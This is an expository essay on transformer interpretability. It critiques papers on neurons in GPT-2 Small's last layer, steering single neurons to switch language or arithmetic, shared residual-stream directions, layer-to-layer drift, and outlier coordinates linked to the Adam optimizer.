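In the second paper, *Darkness Visible*, Balogh names 27 neurons in the same layer and writes out their supposed program as pseudocode. Seven are the consensus neurons. Five "Core" neurons, including neuron 2123, almost always fire together and push predictions towards words such as "the" and "and". Ten "Differentiators" suppress wrong candidates, and five "Specialists" respond to boundaries between paragraphs or clauses. Balogh describes the other neurons, about 3,040, as an opaque store of knowledge that the program routes.

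The named groups and the remainder add up exactly to the layer's output, but this doesn't support the division because any grouping of the neurons would do the same. Ablation is a better test. Removing the Core raised perplexity by 0.2% and removing the Differentiators raised it by 1.3%, while removing the Specialists lowered it by 0.3%. Removing all 20 neurons together raised it by 2.1%, compared with 16.9% for removing the whole layer in the first paper. The 20 neurons are less than 1% of the layer, so they matter more than average, but most of the layer's effect on predictions must involve the others.

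The size of a contribution to the layer's output was a poor guide to its importance. The Core accounts for 54% of the length of the layer's output on tokens where neuron 2123 is strongly active, yet removing it barely changes overall perplexity. This is partly because opposite effects cancel in the average. Removing the Core raised perplexity by 2.4% on tokens where few of the seven neurons fire and lowered it by 0.4% on tokens where most do.

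The names can also mislead about how a neuron acts. Stolfo and colleagues had identified neuron 2378, one of the Differentiators, as an entropy neuron. It lowers the model's confidence largely through the final rescaling, so "suppressing wrong candidates" is at best an incomplete description of it. The 3,040 are the neurons left over after Balogh had named the rest, and Balogh acknowledges that sparse autoencoders might make sense of some of them. The contrast between a readable program and an unreadable store therefore depends partly on where Balogh looked.

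The second paper also argues that the layer should not act when the seven neurons agree, since it then lowers the average probability of the correct next token by 2 percentage points. But in the first paper, removing the layer on such tokens raised perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can be true because perplexity depends on the logarithm of each probability. Suppose the layer lowers the probability of one correct token from 90% to 85% and raises that of another from 1% to 3%. The average falls by 1.5 points, but perplexity on the two tokens improves from about 10.5 to 6.3. Language models are trained on the logarithmic measure, and by that measure the layer is useful even when all seven neurons fire. The neurons track how much the layer contributes rather than whether the model needs it.

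### Numbers that do not match

The two papers report different firing rates for neuron 2123. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* counts a neuron as firing when its output is above 0.1, which gives 11.3% of tokens. Balogh's second paper applies the threshold to the absolute value of the output, which gives 70.9%. This change could account for a large difference, because GELU turns any input between about −1.5 and −0.25 into an output below −0.1, so a mildly inhibited neuron counts as firing only under the second rule.

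But it can't account for all of the difference. The second paper describes a large cluster of outputs with a size near 0.3. GELU never falls below −0.17, so those outputs must be positive and should count under both rules. At a threshold of 1.0 the two rules are identical, yet the first paper reports 6.2% and the second 11.3% for the same neuron, model and collection of text. Neither paper explains this. The group of tokens on which none of the seven neurons fire also differs in size, making up 2.3% of tokens in the first paper and only 0.1% in the second.

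Their findings also differ for the other layers. The first paper finds related structure in the first layer and the last five, while the second finds nothing comparable before the last layer. But the first measured whether neurons exclude one another, and the second measured whether they fire together. The second measure, overlap, is the number of tokens on which both neurons fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Two of the Core neurons have an overlap of 0.998, and no pair in the other layers exceeds 0.384.

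But the same automatic search also failed in the last layer, the only layer known to contain the structure. The highest overlap it found there was 0.123, so it missed the Core that Balogh already knew about. Its failure in other layers is therefore weak evidence that they lack the structure.

The tests on larger models are even less informative. Balogh reused the index numbers of neuron 2123 and the seven consensus neurons from GPT-2 Small in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, and found a weak pattern or none. But neurons within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so neuron 2123 in one model has no special relation to neuron 2123 in another. For GPT-2 Medium, Balogh also reused the layer number, which refers to the last layer in GPT-2 Small but a middle layer in GPT-2 Medium.

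Balogh acknowledges that these are different neurons and leaves a proper search for later. Even so, the first paper treats the failure as possible evidence that clean switching occurs only in small models. The second predicts that the structure will appear in the last layer of larger models. Neither view has been tested. The obvious test would be to repeat the original search in those layers.

### Do knowledge neurons store facts or route them?

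In 2022, Dai and colleagues used the name "knowledge neurons" for neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, that appeared to store particular facts. They identified these neurons by estimating how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. Balogh applied their method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts and concluded that such neurons route facts instead of storing them.

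Eight of Balogh's 27 named neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If the neurons stored facts, the top 20 should differ between prompts about Paris and Jupiter. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero also raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The probability rose for 17 prompts and fell clearly for only one.

This is good evidence that the recurring neurons don't store those facts. A neuron that scores highly for every fact can't distinguish between them, and these neurons seem to suppress the answer. But on average only about seven of each prompt's top 20 were among the named neurons. If removing the shared neurons raised the answer by 10 points and removing a few fact-specific ones lowered it by 2, removing both would still raise it by 8. Removing the two sets separately would show whether the fact-specific ones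 exist.

The evidence for routing is weaker. Balogh describes the named neurons as pushing predictions towards function words such as "the", which would explain why removing them helps a factual answer. But adding to the score of "the" so that it competes with "Paris" is not gating. To call this routing, Balogh would need to show that the neurons change how some other component handles the fact, and there are no later layers where that could happen.

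Balogh argues that the facts arrive through attention instead. In one example, "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the residual stream already favours "moon" before the last MLP layer acts. Ablating attention heads also lowered the probability of correct answers by 1.4 points. But the residual stream entering the last MLP layer also contains the output of 11 earlier MLP layers. An attention head can move a fact that one of those layers wrote, so removing the head would make the correct answer less likely even if an MLP layer stored the fact.

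Balogh cites Geva and colleagues (2023), who found that MLP layers in the middle of a model promote the correct answer during factual recall. To reconcile this with its own results, the second paper suggests that the last layer has a different job because it receives an almost finished prediction. That is plausible, but it abandons the general claim that MLP neurons route knowledge held elsewhere. The experiments cover one layer of one small model and don't establish that claim. They do show that a high contribution score doesn't prove that a neuron stores a fact, though Balogh leaves open whether the original neurons in BERT store facts.

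### Causes that ablation misses

A neuron can help control a switch even if ablating it changes nothing. The two-neuron formula that repairs a noisy control signal c outputs 0 if c is at most 0.4 and 1 if c is at least 0.6. Suppose three neurons each add 0.5 to c, so that c is 1.5 and the output is 1. Removing any one of them lowers c to 1 but leaves the output at 1. Removing two lowers both c and the output to 0.5, and removing all three lowers both to 0. Someone who removed the neurons only one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though the output depends entirely on the three of them.

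The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" behave much like this. We can also miss a cause because later layers may adjust their output to make up for the loss, which can't happen when the neuron is in the last layer.

Redundancy may partly explain why removing neuron 2123 has almost no effect. The rest of the Core fires with it and pushes towards the same words, so the other members could substitute for it. Where few consensus neurons fire, removing the whole Core raised perplexity by 2.4%, compared with less than 0.1% for neuron 2123 alone, so neuron 2123 does belong to a group with some effect. But removing the whole layer raised perplexity by 43.3% when none of the seven fire, so redundancy within the Core hides only a small part of the layer's effect.

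Steering provides a second check. In the three-neuron example, forcing one neuron on while the other two are off raises c from 0 to 0.5, which half opens the gate. Forcing it on more strongly opens the gate fully. A redundant cause can therefore fail the test of necessity but pass the test of sufficiency. Neuron 2123 failed both, although Balogh's steering result applies only to the strength used.

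Neuron 2123 does not carry a control signal by the definition used here, because nobody has shown that it steers anything. Its activation summarizes a state that many neurons share, so a researcher could still use it to tell when the layer is doing unusual work.

### Effects that appear only at a high dose

Steering can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose a later gate opens when its reading along some direction exceeds 0.4, and a neuron adds 0.02 to that reading for each unit of activity. At its normal activity of 1, the neuron adds 0.02 and the gate stays closed. If a researcher forces its activity to 30, it adds 0.6 and the gate opens. The neuron is sufficient to open the gate at that strength, but it plays no part in opening it when the model runs normally.

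To judge a steering result, we therefore need to know how hard the researcher pushed. *Leverage Is Not Reach* provides a useful scale. Steering a neuron adds a multiple t of its write direction v to the residual stream r, and the dose is the size of that addition relative to the stream:

g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. If the residual stream has length 100 and the write direction has length 1, raising the neuron's activity by 34 gives a dose of 0.34. Comparing activations directly would be misleading, because the same increase can barely change the residual stream in one layer and overwhelm it in another.

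Later components rescale the residual stream before reading it, so what matters is how far the push turns the stream towards v. The write directions in the study were almost perpendicular to the stream beforehand. The cosine of the angle between the pushed stream and v is then

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

A dose of 0.34 gives a cosine of 0.32. A dose of 1, which makes the push as large as the stream, gives 0.71. As the dose grows further, the cosine approaches 1, and the stream contains little except the neuron's write direction.

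The text breaks down well before that. With random neurons in five Qwen and Llama models, it became repetitive or nonsensical at average doses between 1.37 and 1.65. In Gemma-3 4B, this happened at only 0.31. A neuron can control a behaviour coherently only if the behaviour changes at a lower dose than the one that breaks the text. The paper calls the range between these two doses the control window. By the paper's own account, this is close to a definition. The testable part is predicting the two limits, and so far the predictions are better for the upper one. For 15 further neurons related to refusing requests, the predictions of whether a window existed were correct in 11 cases, while always predicting one would have been correct in 10.

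### One neuron that changes the language

The "language router" in *Leverage Is Not Reach* is neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B. Pushing the stream along its write direction made the model answer in Chinese instead of English on all 12 test prompts. The model answered in Chinese from the first token at cosines from about 0.32 (a dose of about 0.34) up to about 0.84 (a dose of about 1.5), where the text broke down. Just below that range the switch came late, and at a cosine of 0.20 the model wrote dozens of tokens before changing language.

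Pushing ten random neurons in the same layer equally hard left the model writing fluent English, so the effect was not general disruption. Pushing the language neuron made the model write Chinese even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. These results show that the neuron's write direction is unusual, but it may not be unique. With only ten comparisons, the paper's confidence interval allows up to 28% of the layer's neurons to have a similar effect.

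A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had a similar effect on arithmetic. Pushing along its write direction made the model multiply two numbers instead of adding them, starting at a cosine of about 0.3 to 0.4. The model gave the correct product, so the push changed the operation without impairing the model's ability to calculate. When the push was along the write directions of ten random neurons instead, the model still added correctly. The switch to multiplication never appeared in the first six tokens of the answer. It appeared at the eighth token however strong the push was, until the push was strong enough to make the text break down.

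When the push stopped, the arithmetic mostly went back to addition, but the model usually carried on in Chinese. When the model was given an opening in Chinese, with the neuron left untouched, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. The text already written keeps the language going, so the neuron can start the change without having to maintain it. The paper concludes that the neuron triggers a behaviour that later layers already contain, rather than carrying it out itself.

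These experiments show that a large enough push on the neuron can switch the language, but not whether the neuron normally controls it. A push a third as large as the whole residual stream is enormous for one neuron, and the paper reports that even the neurons selected as controllers mostly have cosines near 0 before steering. To test whether the neuron is necessary, a researcher could give Qwen3-4B prompts that it normally answers in Chinese, set the neuron to zero and see whether the answers change language. If they did not, the neuron might still be one of several redundant causes, or it might matter only when pushed far beyond its usual range.

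### Hundreds of neurons for the same job

Arora and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. For each neuron, they estimated its contribution to the model's output and checked whether that contribution distinguished one language from the other eight. Hundreds of neurons separated the languages well. They were spread throughout the model, with many in the last layers, and the researchers found no single neuron that controlled the output language by itself.

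One Arabic neuron in the last layer accounted for 9.42% of the output score on Arabic prompts and almost none on the others. That is a large share for one neuron, but the rest of the network still accounted for most of the score. Some neurons of this kind may have narrower roles, such as producing a particular part of speech in one language. The prompts also can't fully separate detection from control. A question in French calls for an answer in French, so a neuron that only recognises French in the question could score as highly as one that helps choose the language of the reply.

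The two findings concern different models, but they would be compatible even if they concerned the same one. Arora and colleagues estimated what neurons contribute at their normal activity, while *Leverage Is Not Reach* measured what one neuron can do when pushed. The Qwen neuron ranked in the bottom few percent on a score based on small changes to its activity, but a large push along its write direction changed the language every time. Arora and colleagues' method relies on linear approximations around normal activity, so it could easily miss such a neuron. However, a neuron with almost no effect at normal activity may not help explain how the model usually chooses its language.

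The strength of the intervention may also help explain why Gurgurov and colleagues changed the language only about half the time, even though they added the average activations of hundreds or thousands of language-specific neurons. Average activations are close to what the model normally produces. A single neuron driven strongly can succeed more often than a large group at ordinary strength, but that doesn't make it more important when the model runs normally.

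Arora and colleagues also steered a model at modest strength. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found a neuron that contributes strongly to naming a capital. By multiplying its normal activity by factors from 0 to 2, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state (from Austin to Texas, for instance) on most of their 50 questions. The neuron affects what type of answer the model gives, much as a control signal would. Because its activity never exceeded twice the normal level, the effect is far more likely to reflect what the neuron normally does.

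## Why would a signal with many readers keep a stable direction?

A switch that one neuron computes has no effect until later components read it from the residual stream, where any direction could carry it. The third part of the explanation is that a signal with many readers should keep the same direction, because changing that direction would disrupt every reader.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) offers a related reason why a language model might develop a common format, which is that intermediate results can be "written once and read by many neural processes". This explains why a shared direction would be useful, but not how strongly its readers would keep it from changing. A short derivation gives a rough idea of how strongly, though it is not a finding about trained networks.

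### The cost of moving a shared signal

Suppose a component writes a signal as the vector d, and K later components read it along the directions r₁ to r_K. Each reader works best when its dot product with d is exactly 1. The total error is then

½ Σ_k (r_k · d − 1)²

Suppose also that the error is zero and that all the readers share a read direction of length 1. If d shifts by 0.1 along that direction, every reading rises from 1 to 1.1. The error then rises by ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 with one reader and by 0.25 with fifty.

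During training, a larger error also produces a stronger correction. In plain gradient descent, each update moves a weight in proportion to its effect on the error. All fifty readers contribute to the writer's correction, but each reader's correction depends only on its own error. With a step size of 0.01, one update moves the writer back by 0.05, half of its displacement, and moves each reader by about 0.001. With only one reader, both would move by about 0.001. A writer with many readers therefore adjusts much more than each reader does. Language models usually train with optimizers that rescale each weight's updates by the size of its recent gradients, which would shrink this difference.

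To keep a signal's direction stable as well as its strength, the readers must have different read directions. If they all share one, d can shift at right angles to it without changing any reading, however many readers there are. Suppose instead that half of the fifty readers have the read direction (0.8, 0.6) and the other half have (0.8, −0.6). If d is (1.25, 0), every reading is 1. Shifting d sideways to (1.25, 0.1) changes the readings to 1.06 and 0.94 and raises the error by 0.09.

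Each new read direction removes at most one dimension in which the signal's direction d can shift without affecting its readers. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream, d can shift freely in 767 dimensions if the signal has one reader, and in at least 718 if it has fifty. Components that should ignore the signal restrict d further, because they work best when their read directions have a dot product of 0 with d. In a crowded stream, a shift that doesn't affect the signal's readers is still likely to disturb some of these components. But this constraint applies equally to signals with one reader and signals with fifty, so it can't explain why switches would be more stable than facts.

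However many readers a signal has, the writer and all the readers can still rotate together, because a shared rotation leaves every dot product, and therefore the error, unchanged. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect that components will share a direction, but not that the direction will lie along a coordinate axis. Only components that read the same copy of a signal need to share a direction. A network could rewrite the signal in a new direction halfway through, and the later readers could match the new copy. The next section describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks that give each layer its own rotation.

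### Addition keeps a signal in place

Directions in the residual stream are stable for a second reason, which does not depend on readers. Components only add to the stream, so if a neuron in block 5 adds (3, −3), that pair is still a term in the sum at block 30. A later component has to add (−3, 3) to cancel it. To turn a signal by 45 degrees without changing its length, later components must add a vector 77% as long as the signal.

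The signal's direction persists from layer to layer, but later components can read it more weakly. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the average length of the residual stream grew from layer to layer in the models they studied. Since later components rescale the stream before reading it, a contribution of length 3 makes up 10% of a stream of length 30 but only 2.5% of a stream of length 120. If late readers need the signal at full strength, some component has to write it again, and that component could use a different direction.

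Addition also preserves signals that no component reads, so finding that a direction stays the same over ten layers does not by itself show that its readers are the reason.

### From one neuron to many readers

A neuron is a convenient source for a signal with many readers because its write direction does not depend on the text. Suppose a neuron has the write direction (1, −1), and two later components have the read directions (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1). The dot products are 1.4 and −1. When the neuron's activation is 3, it contributes 4.2 to the first reading and −3 to the second. When its activation is 0, it contributes nothing to either. Both contributions are always proportional to the activation. The neuron computes the signal in a layer with a privileged basis, and its column of W_out writes the signal in a direction that any later component can read with fixed weights.

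When a group of neurons carries a signal, the signal's direction can vary. Suppose two neurons write along (1, 0) and (0, 1). If only the first is active on some texts and only the second on others, each with an activation of 2, the signal's direction differs by 90 degrees between the two kinds of text. A component that reads along (1, 0) gets 2 on the first kind and 0 on the second. A component that reads along (0.71, 0.71) gets about 1.4 on both. A network can therefore still use a group of neurons if the readers combine both write directions.

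If many readers rely on a switch having one fixed direction, a single neuron can provide it without any coordination. But several neurons with nearly the same write direction would work equally well, and they would average out some of each other's errors. Having many readers is therefore a stronger reason to expect a single write direction than a single neuron.

### Directions that many components read

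Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied language models, mainly Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured how widely a model's components read certain directions. They started from global workspace theory, an account of the human brain in which some information enters a shared space where many specialised processes can use it, and looked for a similar arrangement in the residual stream.

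To find candidate directions, they calculated how a small change to the stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts and combined it with the unembedding matrix. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, gives one direction per layer for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. Averaging picks out directions that the model can use in many contexts.

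They then fed each direction on its own into the next MLP layer and compared the length of the layer's output with that for a random direction. Through the first third of the network, Jacobian-lens directions did no better than random ones. In the middle layers, their output was up to about 10 times as long. For the write directions of neurons in the preceding layer, the ratio stayed near 1 throughout the network.

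A long output could come from a few neurons that respond strongly, so they also measured breadth. They took directions from a sparse autoencoder and ranked them by how sharply each one pointed towards a few vocabulary tokens when read through the Jacobian lens. They drew six samples of equal size from different parts of this ranking and, for each neuron, found the sampled direction that best matched its read direction. By chance, each sample would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. At the peak, the sample from the top of the ranking contained the best match for 42% of neurons, and the sample from the bottom half did for 6%.

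Attention heads showed a similar preference. The researchers zeroed the outputs of the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied Jacobian-lens directions between tokens most strongly and faithfully. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens remained in the top 25, compared with 86% after zeroing random heads in the same layers. The model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so these heads seem to matter more for what the model represents in its middle layers than for its next-word prediction.

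These measurements come from weights or from directions in isolation, but another experiment tested whether different computations use the same signal. In prompts about facts such as France's capital, main language and continent, the researchers replaced the lens direction for "France" with the one for "China". If every computation reads the same direction, each answer should change to the Chinese one. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in its lens direction, so the model may represent small numbers in some other way.

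This is good evidence that some directions have many readers. But the choice of directions may explain part of the result, because a direction with a large average effect on later outputs must have a large effect on something in between. The neuron comparison is also evidence against a link between single neurons and shared directions. If single neurons supplied most of the widely read signals, their write directions should have produced longer outputs than random directions did. But the reported figure is a median over 2,000 neurons, so a few exceptional switch neurons could exist without affecting it.

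### Content as well as control

The many-readers argument applies to content as well as control signals, and most examples in the workspace experiments are content, such as "France" and "spider", which are concepts that a computation works on. One example is closer to a control signal. The model had a history of choosing option A and had to repeat or switch its choice, depending on whether the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". Swapping the lens directions for words such as "repeat" and "switch" changed its decision from repeating to switching and vice versa.

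Language gave the opposite result. The model read passages in Spanish, among other languages, and then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, or continue the passage. The researchers replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then named the language as "French" and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So the direction that lets the model talk about Spanish is not what makes it write Spanish, or at least not the only thing that does. The swap left the tokens of the passage unchanged, so the model could also have picked up the language from them.

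The attention weights also suggest that the most widely read directions are mostly content. An attention head's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output weights determine what it copies. Lens directions matched the value and output weights much more strongly than the query and key weights, so the heads move these signals between tokens more than they use them to direct attention. Having many readers may help explain why some directions are shared, but it doesn't distinguish switches from facts, which an answer to the puzzle would have to do.

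Persona vectors are better candidates for control signals with many readers, since a trait such as extraversion affects how a model words almost any reply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers find these vectors from only a verbal description of the trait. As in the steering experiments on confidence, they take the difference between two average activations, here for responses that show the trait and responses that don't. They then add this vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Researchers can also monitor the trait as the model writes by measuring how far the residual stream points along the vector. One set of ten vectors covers both poles of each Big Five personality trait, and researchers can add the vectors together to combine traits.

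Steering with a persona vector changes behaviour only if some later component responds to the vector, so persona vectors have at least one reader. But the change could come from one influential component or from many weak ones. Steering also doesn't show that the trait has the same direction in every layer, because the vector only has to work in the layer where the researcher adds it. To use persona vectors as evidence for the many-readers argument, researchers would have to count each vector's readers and compare the trait's direction across layers.

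### Evidence of drift

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, gave an early demonstration that the format of the residual stream changes with depth. Researchers had been using a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. If "Paris" had the same direction at every layer, the method would show when the model settled on "Paris". It worked reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

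A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ. The matrix A_ℓ can rotate and stretch it, and b_ℓ shifts it by a fixed amount. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the readout would match the model's final prediction. The corrected readouts were much better than the logit lens's. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* describes several later methods that use this kind of correction, and writes the matrix as the identity plus a learned change.

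Setting that change to zero gives the logit lens again, as the 2026 paper points out, so a stream whose directions stayed the same would not need the change.

The drift is gradual. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared layers by their covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. After they removed two coordinates with extreme values, layers farther apart had steadily less similar covariances. A correction they trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with little loss of accuracy, and the loss was larger where the covariances differed more.

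Neither result proves that individual signals change direction. Suppose a stream carries one signal along (1, 0) with a variance of 1, and a later layer adds an unrelated signal along (0, 1) with a variance of 4. On the measure Belrose and colleagues used, the similarity between the covariance matrices before and after the addition is only 0.24, although the first signal still lies along (1, 0). The success of the tuned lens is ambiguous too. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and the lens's advantage came almost entirely from the shift b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

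The Jacobian lens gives more direct evidence. Its directions can be compared with those of the logit lens, which uses the same direction for a token at every layer. In the first third of the network, the two lenses' directions were nearly perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity rose from near 0 to about 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees) between about 38% and 58% of the way through the network, and it approached 1 in the last few layers.

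Even this does not quite measure a signal turning, because a Jacobian-lens direction summarises how all the remaining layers respond to a push, and it can change simply because fewer layers remain. Near the end, little remains except the unembedding matrix, so the two lenses have to agree. The same paper also reports that the similarities among lens directions stay much the same through a long block of middle layers. But they would also stay the same if all the directions turned together, so this result shows only that the directions keep their arrangement relative to one another.

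### Following features from layer to layer

Sparse autoencoders let researchers follow individual features instead of whole layers. Lawson and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers, so that a feature with a constant direction could keep the same dictionary entry throughout. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay active at later ones.

They measured this by the variance of the layers at which a feature was active. If a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, the variance is 0 for each token but 9 for the two together. If it were equally active at every layer from 3 to 9 on both tokens, the variance would be 4 either way. The results looked much more like the first case. For a typical feature, the variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. The same feature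 could therefore appear at many layers, but usually not on the same token.

That result counts against persistence, and Lawson and colleagues call drift a significant obstacle to this kind of analysis. However, the autoencoder kept only the 32 strongest features for each token and layer, so a feature could keep its direction and still fall out of the top 32 as the stream grew and other features became stronger. When Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens's corrections first, features spread over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained. Either those corrections miss much of the drift, or drift is not the main reason that features disappear.

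Whole activation vectors were more stable than this might suggest. Vectors at neighbouring layers were fairly similar, and more so in larger models. But a particular feature can fade or change direction while most of the vector stays the same.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched features from separate autoencoders by comparing their weights. The model's predictions were worse when matched features from an earlier layer replaced those of a later one than when the later layer's own autoencoder reconstructed its activations, so the matched features were similar but not interchangeable.

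Some features keep both their direction and their meaning, at least from one layer to the next. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired features at layers 5 and 6 and compared the automatic descriptions of each pair. The average similarity of the descriptions was 0.682 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.157 for pairs with dissimilar ones. The great majority of the most persistent features responded to a single token, such as the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott".

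Those are content features, and there is no obvious reason why "Cruz" should have more readers than a language switch. A simpler explanation is that the token's embedding is added to the stream at the start and remains in the sum, so a feature that identifies the token can persist without any component preserving it. The finding covers only one step between layers, so we can't use it to compare such features with switches over a longer distance.

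### Do more readers make a direction more stable?

A direct test would count the readers of each feature and measure how far its direction turns over, say, the next ten layers. If the many-readers argument is right, the directions of features with more readers will turn less. None of the measurements above include both quantities for individual features.

*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) comes closer to answering this question. Models with hyper-connections have several parallel residual streams instead of one, and they learn how much each layer reads from and writes to each stream. In a model with four streams, one stream came to dominate both reading and writing, and it was also the smoothest over many layers. From layer 4 onwards, it also contained most of the activity of the model's sparse features.

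We would expect this association if readers stabilised a signal, but the paper measured smoothness between consecutive tokens, not between layers. It also compared whole streams, so it provides little evidence about whether a feature with fifty readers is more stable than a feature with one. The layers also differ in how much they write to the dominant stream compared with the others, not just in how much they read from it, and this could also explain the association.

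In the workspace measurements, the share of neurons that best matched the most strongly aligned features peaked early in the middle layers, where Jacobian-lens directions were also changing fastest relative to the unembedding. Evidently, wide reading can occur in the same part of a network as a changing format. This counts against the stronger claim that a widely read signal must keep one direction through the whole network. It does not refute the argument itself, because the readers at each layer could still share a direction.

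Even a clear correlation between the number of readers and stability would not show that having many readers keeps a direction stable. If a direction happened to persist through thirty layers, components in all thirty could learn to read it, so stability could produce the readers. A frequent, strong signal might also gain more readers and be easier for researchers to match between layers, which would make it appear more stable.

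An experiment on small networks could separate these possibilities. Researchers could train networks in which the same switch controls one, ten or fifty later computations, while keeping the switch's frequency and its total effect on the loss the same. During training, they could shift the switch's write direction slightly, then measure how far the writer moves back toward its old direction and how far the readers move toward the new one. If the derivation describes real training, the writer's share of this movement should increase with the number of readers.

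## Why do trained residual streams have special coordinates after all?

A signal with many readers could lie along any direction in the residual stream, because rotating the stream and every matrix attached to it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. If training were equally likely to produce any rotation, a strong signal would normally spread over many coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a signal of length 30 would have a typical size of 30/√1,280, or about 0.84, on each.

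However, Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large trained transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues found the same thing in a model with 200 million parameters. They called a value an outlier if its size exceeded 6. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had at least one outlier in about 131,000 tokens.

Much of the later research has a practical motive. Engineers save memory by storing activations in fewer bits, and 4 bits allow only 16 values. If those values have to cover the range from −400 to 400, they lie about 53 apart, so 1 and 40 round to the same number.

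### Kurtosis as a test

A count of outliers depends on the threshold, so Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis. The capacity theory used kurtosis to describe how one feature varies across texts. Here it describes how the coordinates of the stream vary at a single token:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

The averages run over the 1,280 coordinates, and μ is the mean coordinate value. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme values raise it sharply. Some papers subtract 3 and report the result as excess kurtosis.

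A stream without special coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. If every feature has a random direction in a large space, each feature's coordinates look like independent draws from a normal distribution, and sums of normal draws are also normal. Suppose instead that 1,279 coordinates are standard normal draws and the last one is 30. The kurtosis is then about 219. A random rotation spreads the 30 over all the coordinates, at about 0.84 each, and the kurtosis returns to about 3.

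The trained model scored far above 3, and randomly rotating its activations brought the score back almost exactly to 3. A high score shows that the coordinates are special, but a score of 3 doesn't rule this out, because features lying along the coordinates could also score 3 if their strengths followed a normal distribution.

### Ruling out the architecture

The rescaling step before each layer does not appear to cause the special coordinates, even though it subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned weight. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that uses one learned weight for the whole vector and therefore treats all rotations alike. The model performed as well as before, and the kurtosis of its activations was, if anything, higher.

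Numerical precision was another possible cause. Computers store a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses part of the small one. A model could reduce this rounding error by keeping large and small signals on separate coordinates. But when the researchers randomly rotated the trained model, its loss of about 3.02 changed by less than it does between two training runs with different starting weights.

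Precision might still matter during training, so they trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, the components all worked in the same axes but communicated through a stream with rotated axes. In the other, each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation. These rotations don't limit what a model can compute, because the learned weights can compensate for them. Both models performed essentially as well as the baseline.

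The residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in both models. In the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared at full strength when the researchers looked at the activations in the axes the components used. In the model with independent rotations, only slight traces remained, mostly in early layers. So a transformer doesn't need special coordinates to work well, and it seems to develop them only when its layers compute in the same axes.

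The optimizer was the remaining possible explanation. Most language models train with Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves as fast as one with large gradients.

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01. Ignoring the step size, plain gradient descent moves them by 1 and 0.01, while Adam moves both by 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradients become 0.70 and 0.71, and Adam again moves both weights by 1. Rotating that step back to the original axes gives 1.41 and 0 instead of 1 and 1. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam therefore makes a different update depending on the choice of axes.

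Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the special coordinates to Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the axes. They did not train a model with a different optimizer, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute.

### Changing the optimizer

In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam with gradient descent plus momentum on a 12-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories. Momentum averages recent gradients but, unlike Adam, doesn't rescale them separately for each weight. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 during training with Adam and stayed near 0 with momentum, though the momentum run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus call the result conclusive. The evidence is strong for this small model, but they don't explain how Adam's rescaling produces the outliers.

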